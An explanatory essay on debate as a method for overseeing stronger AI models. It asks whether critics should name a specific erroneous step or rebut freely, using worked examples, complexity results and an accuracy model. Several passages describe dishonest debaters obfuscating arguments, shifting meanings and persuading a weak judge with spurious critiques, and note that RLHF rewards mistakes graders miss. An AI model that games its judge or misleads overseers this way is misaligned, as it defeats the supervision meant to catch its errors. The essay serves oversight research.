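# Requiring critics to name a specific error: error localisation in AI debate

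## Debate before a judge, and what it means to name an error

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. In the proposer-critic version, one model, the proposer, gives an answer and its reasoning. A second model, the critic, examines or attacks the answer, and a judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the two debaters. Some protocols allow free-form rebuttal, in which the critic may attack the answer however it likes, including by arguing for a different one. Others call for a charge, which is a statement that a specific claim is false or that a specific step does not follow. Researchers disagree about which helps the judge more.

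### Why a weak judge has to assess strong models

Developers train language models in part by grading their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade the outputs, and in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does. Both methods train the model to produce what the grader approves of, so they reward mistakes the grader misses.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how harder tasks are harder to grade. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as making a robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's skill, but the person can recognise success. On the hardest tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to detect. The problem of supervising systems more intelligent than humans is commonly called scalable oversight, the term used in *Humans Correct Their Judgments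 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Irving and colleagues proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws, hypothesising that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

To study this today, experimenters usually have to create the gap between judge and debaters. Some let the debaters read a story that the judge cannot see. Others pair a strong model with a smaller one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using the verdicts of the smaller Flash Lite, because they expect developers to use one generation of models to oversee the next. How the gap is created affects what a critic can contribute. A judge who has not read the story gains a good deal from quotations alone. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky,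 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic has to help check the answer.

### The exchange, and consultancy as its control

In the original game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob counters that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The example includes two styles of criticism, since Bob's opening move attacks Alaska without finding anything wrong with it, while Alice's reply identifies a specific obstacle that somebody could look into.

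The proposer-critic version of debate uses one answer instead of two. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the proposer produces a solution and argues for it, the critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge rules on the solution.

Experimenters test whether the critic adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and no critic replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) set up this baseline as a worst case of RLHF. A non-expert questions an unreliable expert, who must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment with language models as consultants, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

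Forcing a consultant to defend falsehoods may make debate look better than it is, so Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it came up with itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy, where the judge reads speeches for each of two answers but neither speaker responds to the other. This variant bears directly on error-naming because judges see both sides in double consultancy and in debate, so higher accuracy with debate suggests that refutation helps. A gain over ordinary consultancy could also come from seeing both sides.

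### Debate for a verdict and debate as a reward

People can use debate just to settle a question. Carro and colleagues had judges choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. The main measure is how often the final choice is right.

The 2018 proposal presents debate as a training method, in which the judge's verdict is used to improve the model. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times on each exchange and set each debater's reward to its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then adjusts the model, which plays both parts, towards moves that receive higher rewards. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

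Because the critic's reward depends on the judge's vote, a spurious critique, one that alleges a fault the argument does not have, earns the same reward as a true one if the judge believes it. A true critique can also mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge rules on whether the final answer is correct and disregards the quality of the reasoning, and a proposer can make a slip and still reach the right number. If the critic points out that slip and the judge rejects the answer because of it, the judge has ruled incorrectly even though the critique was true.

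### What a charge contains

Error localisation means saying which claim or step of an argument is wrong, and why. A complete charge also gives the judge a way to test that point on its own.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) formally define a critique as a claim together with a witness, an object that certifies an error and that a verifier can check using only a local excerpt of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case, or a mistake in one line of algebra. The verifier takes the witness, the question, the answer and a fixed budget of effort, and returns one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A verifier can often check one allegedly bad step in a 50-page proof, even though confirming that every step is valid may be hopeless.

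An upheld witness establishes a real error. If no critic produces such a witness, the answer may still be wrong, because the result holds only for those critics, that verifier and that budget. Marro and colleagues also concede that some fields, such as subjective evaluation, offer few witnesses.

Critiques vary in how fully they meet this standard. Suppose a proposer offers a short program and claims that it returns the largest number in any list. The first line sets a running maximum to zero, and the rest replaces that value whenever it finds a larger number. The program fails on any list of only negative numbers.

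| Grade | What the critic says | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "This program is wrong." | Recheck everything |
| Named topic | "It mishandles negative numbers." | Look for places where the sign matters |
| Named step | "Line 1 is wrong, because the maximum should not start at zero." | Examine one line and weigh the reason |
| Named step with a test | "Line 1 is wrong. Given −3 and −5, the program returns 0 instead of −3." | Work through one input |

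Philosophers of argumentation developed a similar scale without AI in mind. In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) rank critical reactions by "directiveness", which is how much guidance they give the arguer about what to answer. A plain "why?" ranks low, as does a flat denial, even though it sounds stronger. A reaction ranks higher if it includes a specific consideration that counts against the claim. Van Laar and Krabbe think that disclosing such considerations usually makes for a better discussion, but that the rules should require it only when the critic challenges something the parties had been entitled to presume. Their concern is with the arguer, who has to know what to defend, but a judge has much the same interest in knowing what to check.

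A test is useful only if the judge carries it out. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge who treats the critic's speech as a claim to verify from one who treats it as testimony to summarise. For a judge who summarises, the last row of the table is little more useful than the first.

### Charges and counter-arguments

A critic can also argue directly that the answer is false. Argumentation theory has precise terms for how this differs from naming a specific error. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist named Herbert then tells her that not all swans are white. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to deny her conclusion. A reliable friend, Simon, then warns her that Herbert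 is incompetent. Simon has offered no view about swans, but his warning is an undercutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to stop inferring anything from what Herbert says.

ASPIC+, a formal framework for structured arguments, adds attacks on premises. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) sets out terms for three kinds of attack. Undermining an argument contradicts one of its premises, undercutting it attacks the application of a rule of inference, and rebutting it contradicts its conclusion. A charge undermines or undercuts an argument, a counter-argument rebuts it, and free-form rebuttal allows all three kinds of attack.

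Pollock notes that rebuttal is symmetrical. If Herbert's testimony counts against the observer's generalisation, her generalisation also counts against his testimony. His example is two equally reliable people who come in from outdoors, one reporting rain and the other no rain. With nothing else to go on, a sensible listener withholds belief, but a judge in a debate often has to give a verdict anyway. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, say that such a clash needs some ground for preferring one argument to the other, such as the reliability of the sources. An undercutting attack needs no such preference. If a red light is shining on an object, its looking red is no longer a reason to think it is red, however good the observer's eyes are. An attack on a premise normally does need a preference, because the critic and proposer disagree about whether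 the premise is true. The judge therefore still has a dispute to settle, though a smaller one.

The difference is clearest in deductive arguments such as mathematical proofs. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. Modgil and Prakken therefore allow attacks only on the fallible parts of an argument, which are its uncertain premises and its non-deductive steps. A convincing independent case for another answer shows that a supposed proof contains an error, but not where the error is.

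### Factual errors, fallacies and omissions

A factual error is a false premise, and the critic establishes it by producing evidence against that premise. Charges of fallacy are harder to establish, partly because the word "fallacy" has more than one meaning. *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering* (2002) contrasts the older meaning, an argument that seems valid but is not, with a later one, a wrong move in a discussion. For a judge who wants to know whether an answer is right, the most relevant kind of fallacy is the non sequitur, a step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises.

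Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, examines what a critic has to show. Wilma argues that a department should appoint Jill over Jack because it has so few women on its staff. Bruce can query the figures, or ask why the figures favour Jill, and neither question obliges him to prove anything. If he argues that Jack is better qualified, or objects that Wilma's argument is irrelevant, he takes on a burden of proof. To show that a step is invalid he has three techniques:

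- He can describe a counterexample, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.
- He can construct a parallel argument whose premises are plainly true and whose conclusion is plainly false.
- He can translate the step into logical notation and show that the form is invalid, provided Wilma accepts the translation.

Krabbe considers the counterexample the strongest, and illustrates it with this argument: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not; therefore Harrisburg is. If Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid. The conclusion is in fact true, so a critic can be right that an argument is flawed even when its answer is correct.

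An arguer accused of an invalid step can respond by reinterpreting the argument. Someone who says "it's raining, so we won't go out" can claim an unstated premise, that they never go out in the rain. The step is then valid, and the critic has to attack the premise instead. Or the arguer can say they meant only that the conclusion was probable. Krabbe concludes that a critic can pin an opponent down "but only if she lets us". In a debate, the judge can make that decision in the opponent's place, and has to determine what the proposer meant before deciding whether the conclusion follows.

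An argument with an omission may lack something it needs even if every stated line is true. Marro and colleagues call a criticism of this kind an obscurity claim, whose witness is a specific gap such as a major assertion without justification or a symbol without a definition. Since the critic can't quote a false line, it has to name the place where the missing material belongs and show that it makes a difference. In an example from van Laar and Krabbe, Bruce argues that a test tube holds no living organism because it holds no phosphorus, and a critic could ask whether arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus. That question is specific enough to locate the gap, but whether the gap defeats the argument depends on the biology.

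### One false line in ten

Suppose the question is which day of the week 1 March 2100 will be. The proposer answers Tuesday:

1. 1 January 2100 is a Friday.
2. January has 31 days.
3. So 1 February comes 31 days after 1 January.
4. Thirty-one days are four weeks and three days.
5. So 1 February 2100 is a Monday.
6. The number 2100 divides exactly by four.
7. Every year whose number divides exactly by four is a leap year.
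8. So February 2100 has 29 days.
9. Twenty-nine days are four weeks and one day.
10. So 1 March 2100 is a Tuesday.

Line 7 is false, and it is the first error because lines 8 and 10 go wrong only by relying on it. The error is factual, but small changes would make it a different kind. If line 7 said that *most* such years are leap years, it would be true and line 8 would be a non sequitur. If the proposer left out line 7, the critic could point to an omission between lines 6 and 8.

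A critic using free-form rebuttal might reply: "The answer is Monday. 1 March 2000 was a Wednesday. The following hundred years contain 36,524 days, which is 5,217 weeks and five days, and five days after Wednesday is Monday." All of this is correct, but it does not address any of the proposer's ten lines. The judge now has two calculations that end on different days and has to check both to decide properly. Even that may not help, because the figure of 36,524 is right only if there is no 29 February 2100, and the reply does not mention this. A judge who shares the proposer's belief about leap years will count 36,525 days, arrive at Tuesday, and conclude that the critic made a mistake.

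A critic making a charge might reply, "Line 7 is false. A year that divides by 100 is a leap year only if it also divides by 400. The year 1900 divides by four, and its February had 28 days." The judge can look at a calendar for 1900, which refutes the word "every" in line 7. The calendar does not settle the case of 2100, so the judge also has to confirm the rule about 400. The judge must then check whether the error affects the answer. It does, because with 28 days in February, 1 March falls on the same weekday as 1 February, a Monday. The judge can reject Tuesday without examining lines 1 to 4. If the critic had instead attacked line 4, the judge could have dismissed the charge with a little arithmetic, but would still not know whether the other nine lines were sound.

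## The case for making critics name a specific false claim

In the calendar argument, a judge who accepted the charge against line 7 could reject Tuesday without checking the first four lines. The case for requiring charges is that this saving grows with the length of the argument, so that a judge could rule on work it could never review in full. The case depends on four premises:

1. A wrong argument contains at least one wrong step.
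2. A capable critic can find that step.
3. The judge can rule correctly on one step, even if the whole argument is beyond it.
4. The ruling on that step settles whether to accept the argument.

### A wrong step, and a critic who can find it

In a mathematical proof or a computation, a wrong result always means a wrong step. In an argument from evidence, the error can be harder to locate. If a report rests on 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, yet a critic who examines them one at a time may find none to call false. The error is in the last step, where the report draws a confident conclusion from all 100 claims, so the critic has to name that step.

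Irving and colleagues noticed a similar problem in simulations that include random events. A dishonest debater could choose the events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very unlikely. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point whose strength the proposer has overstated. They wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

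The premise that critics can find errors comes from the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues point out that a proposer much stronger than its critic might tell lies the critic cannot refute, and they propose to prevent this by having the same model play both parts. The two sides are then equally able, but the critic can still miss an error.

### One step the judge can check

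Irving and colleagues illustrate the judge's task with a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice, the critic, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until only a single inference is left. For example, Alice might accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but deny that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, and rule against her.

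Naming the *first* mistake commits a critic to every statement before it, so Alice can't escape by going back and denying the other three statements one after another. Irving and colleagues still expected the example to make readers uneasy. They did not know whether people are good at checking inferences full of words they do not understand, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

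The last premise, that one ruling settles the matter, departs from competitive debating, where debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, so a short exchange can stand in for a huge number of possible arguments. They warned that judges might resist this rule. If Bob makes one stirring point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the stirring one.

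One ruling is not always enough either, because a flawed argument can reach a correct answer. The judge must also check whether the answer depends on the faulty step, as in the calendar argument.

### What an opponent adds

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, can be used to measure how much a critic expands the range of problems a judge can settle. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a single model supplies an answer and supporting evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is hard to find but easy to verify.

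The judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if two debaters take turns and play perfectly. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Go, with a limit on the number of turns, shows where the extra power comes from. A written proof that the first player can force a win would have to cover every possible reply at every turn, and there are far too many to list. But if two perfect players play a single game, the first player will win it if a win can be forced, so the judge can settle the question by checking that the moves were legal and counting the score.

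The same method works for counting. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a very large limit. She also has to say how many fall below half that limit, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only adds and subtracts until then, and finally tests whether that number is prime.

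Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly before a judge who never errs. It shows how much a judge can settle by ruling on small disputes, but it takes for granted that the critic can find the error.

### What went wrong with free text at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. They took questions from a book of short physics puzzles that confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the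 time after reading for at most ten minutes.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored difficult questions, pretended not to understand them or complained that they were too vague, and then asked their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The two sides often repeated slightly different versions of their best points instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

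Dishonest debaters also controlled the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then filling in the details with individually true claims. The team had the impression that an honest debater who could only attack such a case did worse than one who could present a case first. This is a problem for limiting critics to naming specific false claims. When every stated claim is true, the critic has to identify the unstated assumption that makes the breakdown misleading, which is harder than pointing to a false statement.

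Barnes and Christiano's team responded with stricter rules. Both debaters simultaneously wrote down an answer and its supporting claims, then objected to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the topic of the next round, where the debaters again gave supporting claims and raised objections. When they reached the limit on rounds or had no objections left, the judge decided who was right about the last claim, however narrow it was. Judges were told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything the two agreed on and had to rule against a debater they caught lying.

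These rules still let both sides argue for an answer, which addresses some of the framing problems. But they made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a debater could change the meaning of a claim once the debate had narrowed to it. The team illustrated this with the four primes up to 10, which are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each claim is defensible by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

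The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, so the answer can't depend on anything said since. The honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means. If the phrase means numbers above 5 and up to 10, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the range includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition instead. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the inconsistency to the judge. Developers can copy a model easily, but the human debaters had to imitate copying by going back to an earlier round, in good faith, when someone's answer had shifted.

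Barnes and Christiano's team thought that cross-examination helped in several practical cases. In theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, where even the proofs may be exponentially long. The practical evidence is weaker than the theory. The team had dropped its planned statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster. Its reports about free text and its replacement were observations by people who had run the debates, not measured differences in accuracy.

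### Halving a computation of 1,024 steps

The 2018 theorem allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than running the computation once. The simplest protocol repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute.

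Suppose a proposer has added up a ledger of 1,024 entries and claims a closing balance of £50,000. At entry 700 it added £900 instead of £90 and carried the wrong balance forward. The critic has added up the same ledger and reached £49,190. In each round the proposer states its balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the critic chooses which half to dispute next.

| Round | Proposer states its balance after entry | Critic's own figure | Entries still in dispute |
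|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | The same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | £810 lower | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | The same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | £810 lower | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | The same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | The same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | The same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | £810 lower | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | The same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | The same | 700 |

After ten halvings, one entry is left. The judge takes the balance after entry 699, adds £90, and sees that the proposer's next balance is £810 too high. A ledger of about a million entries would take 20 halvings, and the judge would still have only one addition to check.

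At each halving, the critic has to know whether the stated balance is right. The critic picks the first half if the balance is wrong and the second half if it is right. The disputed stretch then always begins with a correct balance and ends with an incorrect one, so the error must lie inside it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the critic finds out whether the balance is right by rerunning both halves of the disputed stretch, which takes 1,024 steps in the first round, 512 in the second, and 2,046 over all ten.

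The critic loses if it picks the wrong half in any round, because the dispute then moves to entries that the proposer added correctly, and the judge will rightly uphold whichever one comes up at the end. A critic who chooses correctly 99% of the time, independently in each round, reaches entry 700 in about 90% of debates. At 95% per round, it does so in only about 60%. A critic might also know from a bank statement that the closing balance is wrong without being able to work out any of the midpoints. If it had to guess in every round, it would reach entry 700 in an average of one in 1,024 debates. A critic facing an obfuscated argument is in much the same position.

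Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version without the halving. The proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic names one location, and the judge checks only that location. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) represent the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The judge reads the location of the gate the critic names, then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. In a circuit of 1,024 gates, the location takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 in total. If the gate is correct, the judge normally rules for the proposer, so under the rules the check on that one gate decides the debate. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models would require as little reading.

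Most important arguments aren't built from logic gates, so the 2023 paper also covers steps that depend on human judgement. In one example, the proposer reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each study it excludes, it must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at only that study. The proposer wins if the share of raters who agree that it is flawed is close enough to 75%.

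Tiny errors in such estimates could still add up over a long review, even if each is too small to catch, so the theorem assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to them. The theorems also cover only work that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong about some of the steps.

### Refereed delegation of computation

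Cryptographers had already worked on disputes like the one over the ledger. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer that gives the same computation to several powerful servers it does not trust. The client is certain to learn the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, as it does when each round halves the part in dispute. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, which the researchers tested on live cloud servers and found practical for the servers and the client.

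The state of a large program is too big for the servers to send back and forth. *Dave* (2024), a later algorithm for settling such disputes, identifies each state by a short fingerprint called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash. The referee only has to verify a single step between two consecutive states. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with several provers, one of them honest, to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues. It also reports that one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is used commercially, in an application where the provers compete and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful.

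Refereed delegation therefore shows that a weak referee can settle long disputes by checking one step, at least when the steps are exact. The error is easy to find because all the servers run the same program, so honest servers must pass through the same states. The first state on which two servers differ shows where one of them went wrong. But in ordinary language, two people can argue honestly for the same conclusion without sharing a single step, so a critic cannot count on finding the error by comparing the proposer's reasoning with its own.

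Some protocols also reduce the verifier's work without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover and no critic for computations that consult an outside source of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same setting to represent human judgement.

### A model of the judge's accuracy

How often a judge would be right under a rule that requires charges depends on three quantities, and a simple model shows how they interact. The numbers are invented for illustration:

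- Half of the arguments contain one error, and the other half are sound.
- The critic must always make a charge. When an argument is bad, the critic names the real error 70% of the time and a sound step 30% of the time.
- The judge rules correctly on 90% of charges, and rejects an argument if it upholds the charge.

Suppose a judge hears 100 bad arguments and 100 sound ones. The critic names the real error in 70 of the bad arguments, and the judge upholds 63 of those charges. In the other 30, the critic attacks a sound step, and the judge mistakenly upholds three of the charges. The judge therefore rejects 66 bad arguments, three of them for the wrong reason. Every charge against a sound argument is spurious, and the judge dismisses 90% of them, so it accepts 90 sound arguments. The judge is right about 156 of the 200 arguments, or 78%.

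If *f* is the share of bad arguments in which the critic names the real error, and *j* is the share of charges on which the judge rules correctly, then with equal numbers of good and bad arguments:

accuracy = ½ + *f* × (*j* − ½)

Accuracy stays at 50% if the critic never finds the error (*f* is zero) or the judge rules by tossing a coin, however well the other performs. The table changes one quantity at a time.

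| Change from the starting case | Bad arguments rejected | Sound arguments accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 78% |
| Critic names the real error 90% of the time | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Critic names the real error 30% of the time | 34% | 90% | 62% |
| Judge rules correctly on every charge | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| Judge rules correctly on 70% of charges | 58% | 70% | 64% |
| Only 10% of arguments are bad | 66% | 90% | 88% |

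Near the starting case, improving the judge raises accuracy more than improving the critic. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points if the judge rules correctly ten points more often, and by four if the critic succeeds ten points more often.

A judge who accepted every argument in the last row without reading it would be right 90% of the time, so that row is less of an improvement than it looks. When errors are rare, most charges are spurious, and even a judge who dismisses 90% of them will reject many sound arguments. Here, 58% of the rejected arguments are sound.

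In the model, the judge is equally accurate on real and spurious charges, which may be too optimistic if critics learn to make spurious charges persuasive. Suppose the judge still upholds 90% of charges against real errors but dismisses only 60% of those against sound steps. The judge then rejects 75% of bad arguments, more than before, but accepts only 60% of sound ones, and overall accuracy falls to 67.5%.

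Requiring the critic to make a charge every time also has a drawback. If the critic could concede when it found nothing wrong, and did so honestly, the judge would accept every sound argument and reject 63% of the bad ones, for an accuracy of 81.5%. But a critic rewarded for beating the proposer has little reason to concede.

Disagreements about requiring charges are largely about these quantities. Those who doubt that critics can find errors in long reasoning expect *f* to be low, and those who think judges are easily misled about single steps expect *j* to be low. Supporters of free-form rebuttal can accept the starting figures and still believe that a judge who hears a full counter-argument would be right more than 78% of the time. If *j* is 90% and free-form debate is right 75% of the time, requiring charges does better only if critics name the real error in more than 62.5% of bad arguments.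 If free-form debate is right 85% of the time, that threshold rises to 87.5%.

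## The case for free-form rebuttal

In 2023, researchers at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic decided to let debaters argue however they liked, although the OpenAI team had given up on free text a few years earlier. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes the plan, which Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted. Two copies of a model defend rival answers to a two-option question. The judge reads the entire exchange as one dialogue, with no tree of claims or instruction to focus on a single disputed point. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge practises on questions with known answers to learn which ways of arguing lead to correct verdicts.

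### Why the judge reads everything

Bowman and Lanham expected free-form rebuttal to be less brittle. In the ledger dispute, a critic that chose the wrong half in one round lost a debate it should have won. A judge who reads the whole debate can overlook a bad move if the rest of the critic's case is good.

The design also changes what happens when nobody finds a fault. In the original game, a claim stands if the opponent cannot refute it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2023) instead wanted the judge to stay at 50–50 when one debater has argued much better but has not made a complete case. He preferred a method that answers fewer questions but gets them right. When a listener asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, he replied that the judge has to check the evidence and the logic, so that the outcome does not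 depend on the debaters raising every important point.

Requiring critics to name a specific error could make debates very long, because Bowman expected a successful case to come close to a proof. According to the draft plan, some questions may be impossible to resolve. The method fails when the simplest argument for the right answer has too many cases for anyone to read, and Irving and colleagues designed their game for those questions. Bowman also worried about blind spots, kinds of argument that people keep misjudging however often someone corrects them.

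### Faults that lie in no sentence

A statement can mislead by omission. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a 2023 e-census. The claim omits that the government will provide the gadgets, so readers may think they have to buy them. A critic who may only point to false sentences could not object to this omission.

Fact-checkers see many such cases. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, classified 2,216 messages that fact-checking organisations had examined, most of them from politicians or social media. Of the 2,052 messages assigned a misleading mechanism, 16% contained something fabricated or altered, 17.6% misled by omission or selective presentation, and 24.8% encouraged an inference that the evidence did not support. One post correctly reports how a measure of US poverty changed under two presidents, but suggests that Trump's policies reduced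 poverty and Biden's increased it, giving too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. Fact-checkers choose messages that look doubtful, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often AI debaters would mislead in the same ways. An ordinary charge can also address an unsupported inference.

The best reply to the omission problem is to have the critic name the implied claim. The judge can check a charge such as "You imply that people must buy a gadget, and that is false, because the government supplies them." A proposer might deny having implied anything, but cross-examination can settle that in advance. For example, the critic can ask whether the proposer claims that the presidents' policies caused the changes in poverty. If the proposer says yes, the critic has a sentence to attack, and if the proposer says no, the judge knows not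 to draw that conclusion.

Yi's results suggest that models can do the first half of this job. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, saw each claim with some background but without the fact-check. Their statements of what a reader would conclude fully matched the reference version in 84–97% of cases. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled. The best model's average F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.52 out of 1. On messages that were not misleading, four of the five models scored below 0.2. A debater would usually have the evidence these models lacked, and only 63 messages in the collection were sound, so the scores may understate how well critics would do. But GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference answers, which people then checked, and this may have made agreement easier.

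Noticing the gap is harder than stating what it implies. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at telling what was missing from a document. They did much better when the researchers marked each gap, but a critic would have to know where the gaps are to mark them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that review clinical notes. When a panel checked the alleged faults, 32.2% of the wrong doses survived the check, but only 6.1% of the omissions did. Listing what a note should contain and looking for each item was more promising. A critic can do the same wherever people agree on what a complete argument includes.

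Many omissions are small enough for a critic to name as a specific error. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews were usually local, such as missing background, and seldom reframed the whole story. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types. Some, such as leaving out comparative data, have an obvious remedy, but others, such as oversimplifying a complex issue, may not be fixable by adding a single sentence.

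Misleading emphasis is even harder to localise. Suppose a report on a drug spends nine paragraphs on a trial that succeeded and one clause on two larger trials that failed. The report has stated every relevant fact. The critic can identify the fault by naming the implied claim that the evidence on balance favours the drug, but this saves the judge little work, because the judge still has to weigh all three trials.

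### False steps and true conclusions

A proven error in an argument does not prove that its answer is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, but the arguments for 24 of those 80 contain an error, as do the arguments for all 20 wrong answers. Even if the critic finds every error and the judge correctly upholds every charge, a judge who rejects each answer with a flawed argument will reject 44 answers, 24 of which are right. The judge will be correct about 76 answers, compared with 80 if it had accepted all 100 without reading them.

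Requiring the critic to show that the conclusion depends on the faulty step would prevent many of these mistakes. This is easy to show in the calendar argument, but some arguments support their conclusion in several independent ways. A historian might date a letter to 1862 from its watermark, its handwriting and a battle it mentions. If the critic shows that the historian misread the watermark, the other two clues still support the date. The judge then has to decide whether they are enough, and so must read more of the argument than the step the critic challenged.

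Even when the conclusion depends entirely on the faulty step, the charge shows only that the conclusion is unsupported, which doesn't make it false. Bowman's judge can reflect this by returning to 50–50. A protocol built on charges could let the judge do the same, so this objection applies mainly to protocols that force the judge to accept or reject the answer.

In the experiment that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes, the NYU team had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. The team dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges could not always tell whether someone had lied. Judges still tended to rule strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Of the roughly two dozen debates that ended in wrong verdicts, about two (8%) involved an honest debater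 who had said something false and been exposed. The problem was uncommon, but a strict rule might have made it worse.

### Evidence for another answer

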